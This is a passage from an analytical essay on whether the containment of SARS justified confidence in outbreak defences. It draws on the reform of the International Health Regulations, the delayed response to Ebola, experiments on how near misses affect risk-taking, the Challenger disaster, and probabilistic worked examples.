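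Michelson stressed that this outcome was not "preordained or guaranteed", and that the next outbreak might be different enough to need other tools. He still expected his proposals, including better reporting and a designated hospital for infectious respiratory diseases in each city or country, to help against many diseases. He treated SARS as a dangerous event that good policy had turned into a success, with room for improvement.

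Despite its more confident title, Brender's chapter describes more of the problems with the response. Thousands of uncoordinated emails overwhelmed WHO during the crisis, and its case reporting system had problems with accuracy, completeness and speed. Thailand and Canada delayed reports to protect tourism, and the United States was reluctant to share data. This contradicts Fidler's claim that every affected state except China reported early and rapidly. WHO had praised the laboratories for setting competition aside, but Brender found that they competed to publish first and that a planned joint publication never happened.

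She was also less sure than Fidler about why China changed course. International pressure may have mattered, but so may the growing outbreak and the scientific evidence that a new virus had come from Guangdong. Michelson pointed out that the same economic pressure could also discourage reporting. Governments that had watched air travel to East Asia collapse in 2003 might be more cautious about disclosing the next outbreak, so one side of Fidler's pincer could weaken the other.

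Both studies support the claim that international cooperation can work. States with no legal duty to report SARS mostly did so, and laboratories on several continents identified an unknown virus within weeks. This one example is enough to show that such cooperation is possible, but neither study provides evidence that the system can stop the next pathogen. That claim is much stronger because it covers diseases nobody has seen yet.

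### What the success account played down

WHO and Fidler both wrote at length about China's concealment, which WHO called "the most important lesson for all nations". But Fidler presented it mainly as something the new system had defeated, which makes the system look better than its early performance justifies. The Canadian search program had picked up signs of an outbreak in China in November 2002. WHO asked the Chinese authorities about them twice in December and received a detailed, reassuring report that described what looked like a normal influenza season. Over the next ten weeks, the virus reached the Hong Kong hotel from which it spread around the world. Unofficial reports eventually defeated the concealment, but only after the virus had left the country.

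China became more open after SARS. When a suspected case appeared in Guangzhou in December 2003, the health ministry told WHO promptly, a response that Anderson praised. The change was incomplete, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ten Years after SARS*. Local officials still preferred secrecy during a 2008 outbreak of hand, foot and mouth disease. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the authorities stopped updating case numbers for more than a week around a national holiday.

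The same article challenged the claim that strong political commitment had been the main cause of China's success. It cited research showing that many of the government's best-known measures began only when the average patient was already infecting fewer than one other person. These measures may have ended the epidemic sooner or protected places the virus had not reached, but they did not start its decline. This suggests that people gave the most visible measures too much credit. It does not mean that SARS burned out naturally, since hospitals in Guangdong had been using infection control since February and other early precautions may have had an effect before the national campaign.

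Toronto is the most direct example of how early reassurance can do harm. Ontario declared an emergency on 26 March, and WHO lifted its advice against travel to the city on 30 April. By mid-May officials believed that local transmission had ended, and hospitals relaxed their SARS precautions. The disease returned at the end of the month (USINFO, 2003). Brender traced the second wave to a patient whom staff had not recognized as having SARS. They did not isolate the patient, who then moved to another hospital. The first wave had affected four hospitals, while the second was concentrated among the workers and visitors of a single ward.

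Officials in Toronto had gone for weeks without detecting a new case and concluded that there were none, but their surveillance had missed a chain of transmission. Once they discovered the mistake, they restored strict infection control, and the last probable case appeared on 12 June. This is a small, well-documented example of a belief in containment leading to weaker protection and then to more illness. Toronto corrected its mistake within weeks, during the same outbreak, but a government that relaxes too much between outbreaks may not discover its mistake for years.

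The virus also escaped from laboratories that were studying it. In late August 2003, a researcher in Singapore fell ill with SARS after a mix-up contaminated his samples. Lee said the virus looked like SARS but the symptoms did not, which shows how hard it was to recognize single cases after the outbreak. In December, a scientist in Taiwan infected himself in a high-security laboratory. Neither infected anyone else. The Beijing cluster of 2004 was more serious because the virus spread beyond the laboratory. WHO's warnings in mid-2003 had focused on animals, undetected patients and the coming winter. All three incidents came from the scientific work that the success account celebrated, though health workers stopped each one quickly.

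### What SARS changed in the International Health Regulations

On 23 May 2005, WHO's member states adopted new International Health Regulations (IHR), which took effect on 15 June 2007. WHO had decided in 1995 to revise the old rules and had published its main proposals by 2002, though people often describe the new rules as a product of SARS. The table, which draws mainly on Fidler and Brender, separates the older ideas from what SARS added.

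| Feature of the 2005 IHR | Position before SARS | What SARS added |
|---|---|---|
| WHO may act on unofficial reports | Already proposed | WHO relied on such reports in 2003, and member states approved the practice that May |
| States must report any possible "public health emergency of international concern" | Already proposed as a replacement for the list of three diseases | A clear example of a disease the old list missed; a single case of SARS must now always trigger a report |
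| WHO may issue recommendations during an emergency | Proposed, but only with the affected country's advance agreement, according to Fidler | WHO acted in 2003 without waiting for agreement |
| An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises WHO | No decision procedure in the 2002 proposals | WHO's expert groups in 2003 served as a model |
| States must maintain "core capacities" to detect and respond to outbreaks | Old rules covered only facilities at ports and airports | Overwhelmed hospitals strengthened the case for national standards |

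The 2005 rules let WHO's director-general declare a public health emergency of international concern after hearing the committee's advice, an idea that largely predated SARS. The outbreak mainly sped up negotiations that Fidler said had been going poorly. Core capacity requirements are harder to trace to one event. Bioterrorism experts had been asking for stronger national surveillance before 2003, but SARS exposed how little spare capacity many hospitals had.

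Governments used the 2005 rules to take back some of the freedom that WHO had used in 2003. Canada and the Philippines had complained that WHO did not consult them about its travel advice. The rules generally require WHO to consult the affected country first, although it can still act without that country's consent. The rules also did not let WHO enter a country uninvited or punish one for failing to build its core capacities. By 2014, only about a third of member states had told WHO that they met the required standard.

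These reforms suggest that governments were not simply complacent, because they would not have spent years rewriting a system they thought was good enough. But governments were better at changing the rules than at paying for the staff, laboratories and hospital beds needed to carry them out.

### Was the success account overconfident?

Institutions rarely claimed outright that they could stop any future outbreak. Brundtland's "just barely" does not fit easily with a charge of simple overconfidence, and WHO's May report named weak surge capacity (the ability to handle a sudden rise in patients) as one of two major challenges. In the World Medical Association's *Developed World Warned to Avoid Complacency over SARS*, its president, James Appleyard, warned that there was "no room for complacency or denial". He also said complacency had crept into developed countries "over several years", during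 which some, including the United Kingdom, had let their public health systems run down. If he was right, the complacency began before SARS, and the success of 2003 could at most have prolonged it.

Some of these statements were overconfident in how they extended the lessons of SARS. WHO's expectation that the improvements of 2003 would help in an influenza pandemic was reasonable, since faster reporting helps against almost any disease. But it could easily be read as a promise that the same measures would contain influenza, which modelling published the following year contradicted. In *The lessons of Sars*, Brundtland argued that if the world could unite against SARS, "we should be able to address other health scourges", but unity is only part of what determines whether a disease can be stopped.

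Later accounts could also omit the caveats. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *SARS*, subtitled "A Pandemic Prevented", said that scientists and government leaders had prevented a pandemic when they "sprang into action". That claim is defensible, but it leaves out that WHO's director-general had called the result a narrow one. An official without time to study the epidemiology would also be most likely to remember this version.

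The West African Ebola epidemic was the first strong evidence that the post-SARS system could not be relied on to stop the next dangerous outbreak. Guinea's outbreak was public by 23 March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days later, after about 1,700 reported cases and more than 900 deaths. In 2003, WHO issued its first global alert on SARS 29 days after China's first official report. A global alert is not the same as a formal emergency declaration, and WHO did send experts to West Africa in the spring of 2014. Still, WHO acted faster in 2003, without clear legal authority, than in 2014, when it had a procedure designed for such emergencies.

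Lack of information cannot explain those months. Ebola had spread unnoticed for about three months before March because local surveillance failed, but after that WHO knew about the outbreak from official reports and aid workers. On 21 June Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, publicly described the epidemic as out of control. Fidler's pincer addresses governments that hide outbreaks, but it does little when WHO already knows and does not act, or when a country lacks the beds and staff to isolate its patients.

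According to internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015, some WHO officials feared in June 2014 that declaring an emergency would anger the affected governments and harm their economies. An independent panel commissioned by WHO also criticized the delay in 2015. This supports Guilloux's doubts about WHO's freedom to act. It is weaker evidence that pride in SARS made WHO complacent, because the officials were worried about the consequences of raising an alarm. WHO had declared its first emergency under the new rules in April 2009, about a week after learning of the swine flu virus, and critics had later accused it of exaggerating the danger.

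## What do experiments show about how people read near misses?

Nobody can know how WHO officials would have handled Ebola in 2014 without the memory of SARS and swine flu, but experiments can compare, on a small scale, people who know about a near miss with people who don't. Researchers give two groups the same facts about a hazard, tell only one group about an earlier lucky escape, and ask everybody for a decision. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, who led much of this research, found that people usually take more risk after a near miss, but that the effect depends heavily on how they interpret the escape. Researchers using other methods have had mixed results.

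### Rating a lucky manager

In 2008, Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped prevent failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

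This is an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision maker could have known at the time. Suppose a manager launches a spacecraft with a fault that has a one in four chance of destroying it. The decision is equally bad whether or not the spacecraft survives, but three out of four managers who make it will look competent afterwards. Dillon and Tinsley argued that when nobody holds these managers to account, they and their organizations lose a chance to learn.

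Health ministers can benefit from the same bias. Because SARS relies heavily on superspreading, most chains of infection that start with a single imported case die out on their own. Most ministers who did nothing would therefore have the same record as ministers who had prepared well.

### Riskier choices at the same stated odds

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change people's own decisions. In one experiment, all participants saw the same data on past failures, but only the near-miss group also read a paragraph about a near miss. They also used a computer simulation, with payoffs for students, in which participants entered each day's operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage. People who knew about a near miss were more likely to choose the riskier option.

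To explain this, Dillon and Tinsley distinguished statistical risk, which people can calculate from the numbers they have, from perceived risk, which is how dangerous a situation feels. Participants with near-miss information felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers speculated that people calculate probabilities by following rules, while the feeling of danger comes from associations in memory. For example, two homeowners may both know that a storm has a 10% chance of damaging their houses, but that 10% may feel less threatening to the one who has sat through three harmless storms.

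Dillon gave a similar explanation for later results in *Close encounters*. Risk depends on an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, and she thought near misses mainly changed how people felt about the danger or the consequences. If she is right, repeating the official probability will do little to correct the effect, because people already know it. But real outbreaks rarely come with agreed odds, so a good outcome may sometimes be a legitimate reason to feel safer.

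In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. Some of those with near-miss information chose no insurance at all, according to a press release on Newswise.

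In another experiment, participants were asked whether they would evacuate before a hurricane. The researchers varied the stated probability of damage and still found a strong effect of near-miss information. Dillon said in the press release that people may acknowledge the role of chance and still come to see a good outcome as "more of a sure thing". The scenarios were hypothetical, although the press release described the participants as people who had experienced a near miss.

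### "Almost happened" and "did not happen"

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that a near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. People who saw the event as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

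*Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) distinguishes between resilient and vulnerable near misses. A near miss is resilient when people take the absence of disaster as a sign that the system is strong, and vulnerable when they take the narrowness of the escape as a sign that it is weak. The terms describe how people see an event, so the same event can be resilient to one person and vulnerable to another.

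According to Dillon, escaping a hazard without any damage can make it seem less threatening, while signs of harm make people think about how vulnerable they are. A family whose house survives a storm intact may conclude that the house is safe. If the same storm also drops a tree on their neighbour's empty car, they are more likely to think about what would have happened had somebody been sitting in it, even though their own house is still undamaged.

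The vulnerable reading may only cancel the harmful effect of a near miss, without making people more careful than before. Risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, who reviewed this research during the Ebola scare in the United States, reported that people told about a vulnerable near miss were about as likely to take precautions as people told nothing (Sandman, 2014). If 60 out of 100 people would normally evacuate, for example, a resilient near miss would reduce that number, and a vulnerable one would leave it at about 60. By this account, an institution that sees an outbreak as a narrow escape avoids complacency but does not necessarily prepare better.

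Sandman made an exception for very vivid and frightening events, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant was badly damaged, but little radiation escaped and nobody died. Both the public and the industry knew the release was small, but the public saw a serious accident that showed how nuclear power could go wrong, while the industry saw evidence that it was safe. Nuclear plant operators had more reason to credit the plant's defences, and health agencies may have a similar reason to credit their own work when an outbreak ends.

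### Results from other researchers

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, tested near misses with real money. They recruited 160 people at a laboratory in Essen, Germany, and had them buy or sell insurance against losses on a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of them black. If the wheel stopped on black, an uninsured player lost 18 units of experimental currency, worth €14.40 if the researchers later drew that round for payment. A near miss was a spin that stopped next to black. Everybody could see the odds, so a near miss gave no information about the next spin.

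When chance set the price, near misses did not significantly change how much people thought the insurance was worth. But a near miss made participants more cautious when they traded with one another. Buyers raised their bids by an average of 0.256 units, and the average bid in the experiment was 2.219. Sellers also asked for slightly more, though the evidence was weaker. Heinrich and colleagues suggested that people may have changed their offers because they expected others to do so.

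These results contradict a simple rule that near misses make people reckless, but they are not strong evidence against the earlier experiments. Each person saw only about two near misses, and only 32 people valued the insurance without seeing what others did, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The sense of resilience may also depend on having a defence to credit for the lucky result, such as a sturdy house or a capable health service, and a roulette wheel has none.

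Where the wheel stops may also matter. Heinrich and colleagues cite another roulette experiment, by Wu and colleagues in 2017, in which people became more cautious if the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious if it stopped just after. A wheel that stops just short seems to be heading for a loss, which makes it easier to think that the loss almost happened. Most of the near misses in Essen were of this kind, so participants there could have been more cautious because of a vulnerable reading. The Essen researchers could not confirm this because they did not ask participants how they had interpreted the spins.

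Hurricane Dorian was a real near miss for Florida. In late August 2019, forecasters expected it to strike the state, but it turned away. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 871 residents of threatened areas, conducted over five days as the storm approached, and a second survey of 255 of them several months later. Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, a small but statistically significant change. Residents' estimates of the probability of a flood and the cost of repairs did not change significantly.

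This resembles the mechanism Dillon and Tinsley proposed, in which the feeling of danger declines while the estimated probability stays about the same. But people naturally worry more when a dangerous hurricane is approaching than months later. The researchers had no comparison group from an area the storm had hit, so they could not tell how much of the decline came from the near miss. They also found no significant change in concern about the consequences of a flood, although one would expect a change if the mechanism were at work.

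Some surveys, however, find that people who have had near misses rate risk as high. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland about farm accidents. About a quarter of the students, 106 people, had had a close call in the past year. Most of them rated the risk of injury as high, from 78.3% for injuries involving livestock to 90.6% for general risk to themselves. Among the 58 students who had suffered a severe injury, the share was 98.3%. The close calls may have made students more aware of danger. Students who already worried about accidents may also have been more likely to notice and remember close calls, or those with close calls may have done more dangerous work.

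Older field evidence is also hard to interpret. Heinrich and colleagues mention data from 1978 suggesting that people let flood insurance lapse after escaping damage. That could be complacency, but people may also buy too much insurance out of fear after a flood and later correct the mistake. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996 that found little sign of a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones seemed false.

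Together, the experiments provide good evidence that a lucky escape can make people less careful even when they know the odds, but they do not establish that it usually does so outside the laboratory. Given the roulette and farm studies, Sandman went too far in calling the research "unequivocal" in showing that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming.

### Evidence on disease

Two studies of COVID-19 looked at how earlier health emergencies affected people, but neither isolated the effect of a near miss. *Does Public Health Emergency Experience Have an Impact on Individual Reactions* analysed 1,000 questionnaires from China and found that personal experience of an earlier emergency had little effect on how risky people thought COVID-19 was, but a significant effect on whether they protected themselves. This suggests that experience can change behaviour in ways that questions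 about perceived risk do not measure. For example, someone who learned to wear a mask during an earlier outbreak may do so again without being more afraid.

Health workers interviewed for *COVID-19 prevention and preparedness among healthcare workers in Sierra Leone* said that, because of Ebola, they at first expected COVID-19 to be equally lethal. Ebola had been a disaster in Sierra Leone, so their reaction is better evidence of how people remember a disaster than of how they remember a near miss. As COVID-19 cases declined, some workers came to think their own risk was low. That was partly a sensible response to less infection, so it does not by itself show complacency.

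Sandman saw a more direct parallel in hospitals. After two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient, he pointed out that every nurse has broken infection-control rules at some time without anybody becoming infected. A nurse may learn from this that breaking the rules does no harm. That is often true with ordinary infections, but acting on it with Ebola can be fatal. He called this "learned overconfidence". It plausibly explains how safe experience with one disease could mislead people about another, but he offered it as an interpretation and had no measurements of what the Dallas nurses believed.

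### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Experiments usually ask one person for one decision, but institutions make many connected decisions over years. The best-known study of how an organization can get used to near misses is Diane Vaughan's account of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber O-ring seals to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Engineers had found erosion in the seals after earlier flights, but the shuttle had always returned safely.

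On 28 January 1986, NASA launched Challenger at a temperature of 36°F (2°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan, a sociologist, began her research expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but she concluded from the original records that NASA had consistently followed its own procedure for deciding whether to fly.

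Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for how an organization comes to accept a departure from its safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. At NASA, engineers examined the damage after a flight, tried to correct its cause, for example by adding heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The safe return of the next flight seemed to confirm that they had understood the problem. They assessed later damage against a standard that already allowed for some erosion.

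In *System Effects*, Vaughan explained why the engineers did not see the damage as a clear warning. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which persuaded them that a repair had worked. Some damage was worse than they had thought acceptable, but the circumstances were so unusual that they did not expect it to happen again. Other damage occurred so regularly that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The shuttle also had problems with many parts on every mission, so one more problem did not stand out.

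NASA's schedule and hierarchy made these judgements hard to correct. The agency needed to keep to its schedule to secure money from Congress each year. It stopped flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long investigation of a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior administrators knew about the O-rings, but they relied on the project teams for technical analysis, so they received the facts together with the conclusion that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, meaning that senior administrators could miss how serious the problem was without anyone hiding anything from them.

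By the time of the accident, 24 launches without a failure had strengthened NASA's belief that the shuttle was operational rather than experimental. The pattern recurred with insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's external tank during launch. NASA had accepted the problem for years when, in 2003, a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. The board that investigated the Columbia accident, whose staff included Vaughan, found many of the same organizational causes.

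Her account is good evidence that sensible people who follow the rules can collectively misread a series of near misses. It doesn't show how often this happens, because she studied problems that ended in disaster. NASA accepted many other faults that never destroyed a shuttle, and without counting those we can't tell how strong a warning the O-rings were. Tinsley's later observation that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses has the same limitation, because most near misses might lead to nothing even if every disaster followed one.

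Vaughan's concept only partly fits outbreaks. Engineers repeatedly flew the same type of vehicle, while SARS, MERS and Ebola were different diseases that appeared years apart. Containing an outbreak is also not a departure from a safety standard. The concept fits better where many governments did not meet an official standard, such as the core capacities that the International Health Regulations require. Each year without a pandemic could have made this shortfall seem more acceptable, though governments could also have fallen short because they lacked money.

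### Applying the research to the three outbreaks

Applying these findings to SARS, MERS and Ebola is an inference, because the main experiments were about space missions, storms and oil drilling. They also measured choices soon after people had read about a near miss, whereas the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, almost 17 years after the SARS outbreak ended. An effect could fade in that time, or it could persist in plans and budgets that stay in use after the people who wrote them have left.

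Governments also decide in groups. When some members of a group have experienced a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one, nobody knows which experience will dominate once they share them. Dillon named this as a question for further research. In the roulette study, people were more cautious when they traded with one another, and in the Florida survey, people worried more about floods if those around them thought they should prepare. Neither study involved a health ministry, where officials also have to defend their budgets and reputations.

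Despite those limits, the research gives some idea of which reading each outbreak would encourage. People would probably lean towards the resilient reading if they saw little harm themselves and could credit an obvious defence, and towards the vulnerable reading if the outbreak caused visible damage nearby.

| Outbreak | Features that favour the resilient reading | Features that favour the vulnerable reading |
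|---|---|---|
| SARS | Few cases in most countries; widely visible isolation and quarantine; an official announcement that transmission had ended | Many infected health workers; a second wave in Toronto; hospitals under severe strain |
| MERS | Outbreaks that kept ending; a low number of cases that could come to seem routine | Deaths of more than a third of confirmed patients; 186 cases in South Korea from one traveller |
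| Ebola | Very few cases outside West Africa; successful control in the other countries it reached | More than 11,000 deaths in West Africa; two infected nurses in Dallas |

The most important piece of luck with SARS was that patients were barely infectious before they fell ill. It was also the hardest to see. Television viewers could watch nurses in protective suits and passengers having their temperature taken, but not when patients became infectious. Officials who knew only that the outbreak ended after patients were isolated had an obvious reason to credit isolation.

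The prediction also varies by place. For most people in Britain or the United States, SARS was a foreign outbreak that ended before it did much damage at home, which favours the resilient reading. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto saw it spread through their own hospitals, which gave them much more reason to think that something worse had almost happened.

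## How much confidence does a contained outbreak justify?

An official who saw SARS end after hospitals isolated their patients had some reason to feel safer. How much reason depends on whether weaker defences would also have ended the outbreak. Containment is evidence of strong defences only if it was more likely with strong defences than with weak ones.

An outcome can be consistent with a hypothesis and still count against it. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) illustrates this with a blue bus that may or may not run on a city's Main Street. Of every 100 buses in the city, 40 run on Main Street, and 12 of those are blue. Of the other 60, 36 are blue. Blue buses are not unusual on Main Street, but only 12 of the 48 blue buses run there, so learning that a bus is blue lowers the probability that it runs on Main Street from 40% to 25%.

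The containment of SARS could mean that our defences are strong in general, or that they work well against pathogens that are easy to contain and badly against the rest.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers for illustration. A country has one of two defences, G (for "general") or E (for "easy"), and nobody knows which. Whether a pathogen is easy or hard to contain depends on its R0 and its θ, the share of transmission without symptoms. Both defences contain easy pathogens 90% of the time, but G contains hard ones 80% of the time and E only 10%. At the start, the two defences are equally likely, so the chance of containing a hard pathogen is halfway between 80% and 10%, or 45%.

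The country then has three easy outbreaks and contains them all. The probability of this was 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, under either defence, so the odds between the two defences stay even. The chance of containing a hard pathogen therefore stays at 45%, and would still be 45% after a hundred more easy successes.

Another observer might see the same three successes but take the pathogens for random draws from a world where half of all pathogens are hard. This observer expects Defence G to contain an average outbreak 85% of the time and Defence E 50% of the time. The probability of three successes in a row is then about 61% under G and 12.5% under E. The observer concludes that there is about an 83% chance that the country has Defence G, and about a 68% chance that it would contain a hard pathogen.

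| What happens | Probability of Defence G | Chance of containing the next hard pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| The country contains three easy outbreaks | 50% | 45% |
| An observer takes those three for random draws | 83% | 68% |
| The country contains one hard outbreak instead | 89% | 72% |
| One hard outbreak escapes instead | 18% | 23% |

The observer's arithmetic is correct, but the three outbreaks were not a random sample. Counting SARS, MERS and Ebola as three victories over dangerous new diseases would be the same mistake, and an easy one to make because these diseases are so deadly. The share of patients a virus kills, even if it is more than a third of confirmed cases, is a poor guide to whether isolation can stop the virus from spreading.

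Between SARS and COVID-19, governments faced one hard test, the 2009 influenza pandemic, which they failed to contain. By the logic of the example, that one failure should have counted for more than all the contained outbreaks together. But the test was imperfect, because the disease was milder than many had feared, which gave governments less reason to keep trying to stop it.

### How close the outbreak came to escaping

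The example records only whether the country contained each outbreak. Officials usually know more than that, and some of it can help distinguish the two defences even when every pathogen is easy. Suppose Defence E contains 50% of easy outbreaks comfortably and 40% narrowly, while Defence G contains 80% comfortably and 10% narrowly. If a country contained three easy outbreaks comfortably, the probability that it has Defence G would rise from 50% to about 80%. If it contained two of the three only narrowly, that probability would instead fall to about 9%, even though its record would still show three successes in three outbreaks.

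*Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, a set of American aviation statistics, uses three similar classes. In the first, the aircraft missed each other by chance, usually by less than 100 feet (30 metres). In the second, they would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted, and in the third, they were unlikely to collide whatever the pilots did. These classes roughly match near misses, earned successes and false alarms. *Reducing mid-air collision risk in controlled airspace* (Brooker, 2005) calls a situation hazardous if its outcome was not "system controlled" and some of the possible outcomes were seriously harmful. By that test, officials only partly controlled the case of the Singaporean doctor who flew home with SARS, because they could not act until he had telephoned a colleague.

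Safety managers can also measure how close a system came to its limits. In Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), Carl Macrae describes an airline crew that landed with only slightly more than the required emergency fuel after delays and a snowstorm. The airline's risk managers investigated because the aircraft had nearly used up a safety margin, even though it was not about to crash. A health service could similarly measure how close it came to running out of isolation beds, or how many contacts its staff failed to trace in time.

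Response times are especially useful because officials can measure them in an outbreak that is easy to contain and compare them with what a harder one would require. SARS patients in Hong Kong went into hospital after a delay of two days or more, which was short enough to contain SARS. But the same delay would take up at least half of the infectious period of influenza, as officials could have worked out in 2003.

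The explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured nearly 200, shows what can happen when managers measure performance on the wrong hazard. In the same issue of Risk&Regulation, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins explains that the refinery judged its safety by injury statistics, which mostly reflect slips, trips and falls. The injury rate was low, but in the ten years before the explosion, the tower involved had released clouds of flammable vapour six times without an explosion. The company investigated each release but didn't question the basic design that allowed it. The case shows that a good record on common, minor hazards can coexist with very poor control of a rare, catastrophic one, although, like the Challenger case, it doesn't show how often such warnings end in disaster.

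### Learning from events that almost happened

Organizations that face rare disasters have few chances to learn from them. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) considered two strategies for dealing with this problem. An organization can study the few events it has had in much more detail, or it can simulate events it has not had, including by working out what would have happened if a near miss had gone slightly differently.

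March and colleagues also noted that an organization needs to agree on an interpretation of its history as well as find a correct one, and that these aims can conflict. Ministers, hospitals and WHO could easily agree that good public health stopped SARS, and this was partly true, but their agreement did not make it a good guide to the next virus. March and colleagues also did not think that the methods they observed would necessarily lead to valid knowledge or better performance.

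Fraser and colleagues' comparison of SARS with influenza was in effect a simulation of this kind. A health ministry could have repeated it by taking the delays and the number of isolated patients from its last outbreak, changing θ from 0.11 to 0.44, and checking whether the number of cases still fell. This would have cost almost nothing, and the ministry would have learned about a pathogen that is harder to contain before having to face one.

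Nuclear engineers have developed this kind of analysis furthest. They have detailed models of how combinations of faults could damage a reactor's core. As *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes, when a component fails, analysts set its probability of failure in the model to one and recalculate how often core damage would be expected in that condition. If the condition lasts for a time T, the probability of core damage during that time is:

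P = 1 − e^(−F × T)

F is the recalculated frequency of core damage. Analysts then subtract the probability for a normal plant over the same period. Suppose a plant would normally suffer core damage once in 100,000 years, but a broken pump raises this to once in 1,000 years, and nobody notices for a month. The probability of core damage in that month is about 1 in 12,000. Even if no damage occurs, the plant has run as much risk in one month as it normally would in more than eight years.

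After an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of power, analysts set the probability of that event to one and estimate how likely the remaining defences were to fail. An imported case of SARS is a similar starting event. *The fair reward problem* (2019) points out that where accidents are rare, their absence is a poor measure of performance, and that the nuclear industry has had few accidents but hundreds of significant precursors to learn from. Most other industries lack the detailed models used for this kind of analysis. Estimates for an outbreak would be much rougher, because nobody has mapped a country's hospitals, travel and personal contacts in comparable detail.

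Exercises can also simulate a hard pathogen, but they are informative only if a weak defence would probably fail them. If officials know the scenario in advance and every laboratory result arrives on time, Defence E may pass as easily as Defence G. A realistic exercise would include infected people without symptoms, late test results and staff who are off sick. If Defence G passed such an exercise 80% of the time and Defence E only 20% of the time, one pass would raise the probability that the defence is G from 50% to 80%.

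Finding a danger in this way doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on it. Tamuz (2004), who co-wrote the 1991 paper, gives an example from aviation in *Understanding Accident Precursors*. Analysts at a confidential American reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. The information did not reach the right decision makers, who took no corrective action until the turbulence had led to several accidents. Tamuz also warns that because pilots report voluntarily, a change in the number of reports doesn't reliably show a change in safety. Outbreak reports have a similar problem, because a country that looks harder for outbreaks will find more of them.

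### What successes do prove

SARS would have kept spreading if health workers hadn't stopped it, so it would also be a mistake to dismiss its containment as luck. The worked example makes success look uninformative partly because it leaves out the possibility that the country's defences are useless.

Suppose a third possibility, Defence U, contains easy pathogens only 10% of the time and never contains hard ones. If all three defences are equally likely at first, the chance of containing a hard pathogen is 30%. After three easy successes, Defence U is 729 times less likely than either of the others, and the chance of containing a hard pathogen rises to 45%. The successes are strong evidence that the country can find and isolate patients, which it would also need to do against a harder virus. But Defence G and Defence E are equally likely to produce easy successes, so more of them would hardly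 raise the figure above 45%.

The example also assumes that G and E are equally good against easy pathogens, which is probably too strict. A health service that can handle a hard virus is likely at least slightly better with an easy one. If G contained 95% of easy outbreaks and E 85%, three successes would raise the probability of G to 58% and the chance of containing a hard pathogen to 51%. That is an improvement, but much smaller than the rise to 68% that the mistaken observer calculated.

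Containing an outbreak is also stronger evidence of skill when the outbreak was hard to contain. Ending the spread of SARS in Hanoi or Singapore took a great deal of skill. One imported case of MERS with no further infections is very weak evidence of a country's skill, because the virus rarely spreads outside hospitals.

A government that attributes every good result to luck can't tell which of its measures worked, and may cut the ones that did. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022), an aviation safety organization, argues that organizations can learn from ordinary operations without waiting for something to go wrong, partly because everyday work can reveal slow changes before they cause an accident. This approach is compatible with caution about outcomes because it involves studying how people achieved a success as well as counting it.

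### When a near miss justifies a lower estimate of risk

Tinsley and colleagues wrote that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur "illegitimately" underestimate later danger. The criticism is fair if people already know the odds, because one lucky result can't change them. When the odds are unknown, avoiding a disaster is evidence about them, and it can be reasonable to lower the estimate of danger somewhat.

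Grilo (2024) compares two hypotheses in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, one in which a dangerous year has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and one in which it has a 5% chance. Twenty dangerous years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence for the second hypothesis, because they would be about 375,000 times as likely under it. Three such years would be much weaker evidence, since they would be only about seven times as likely.

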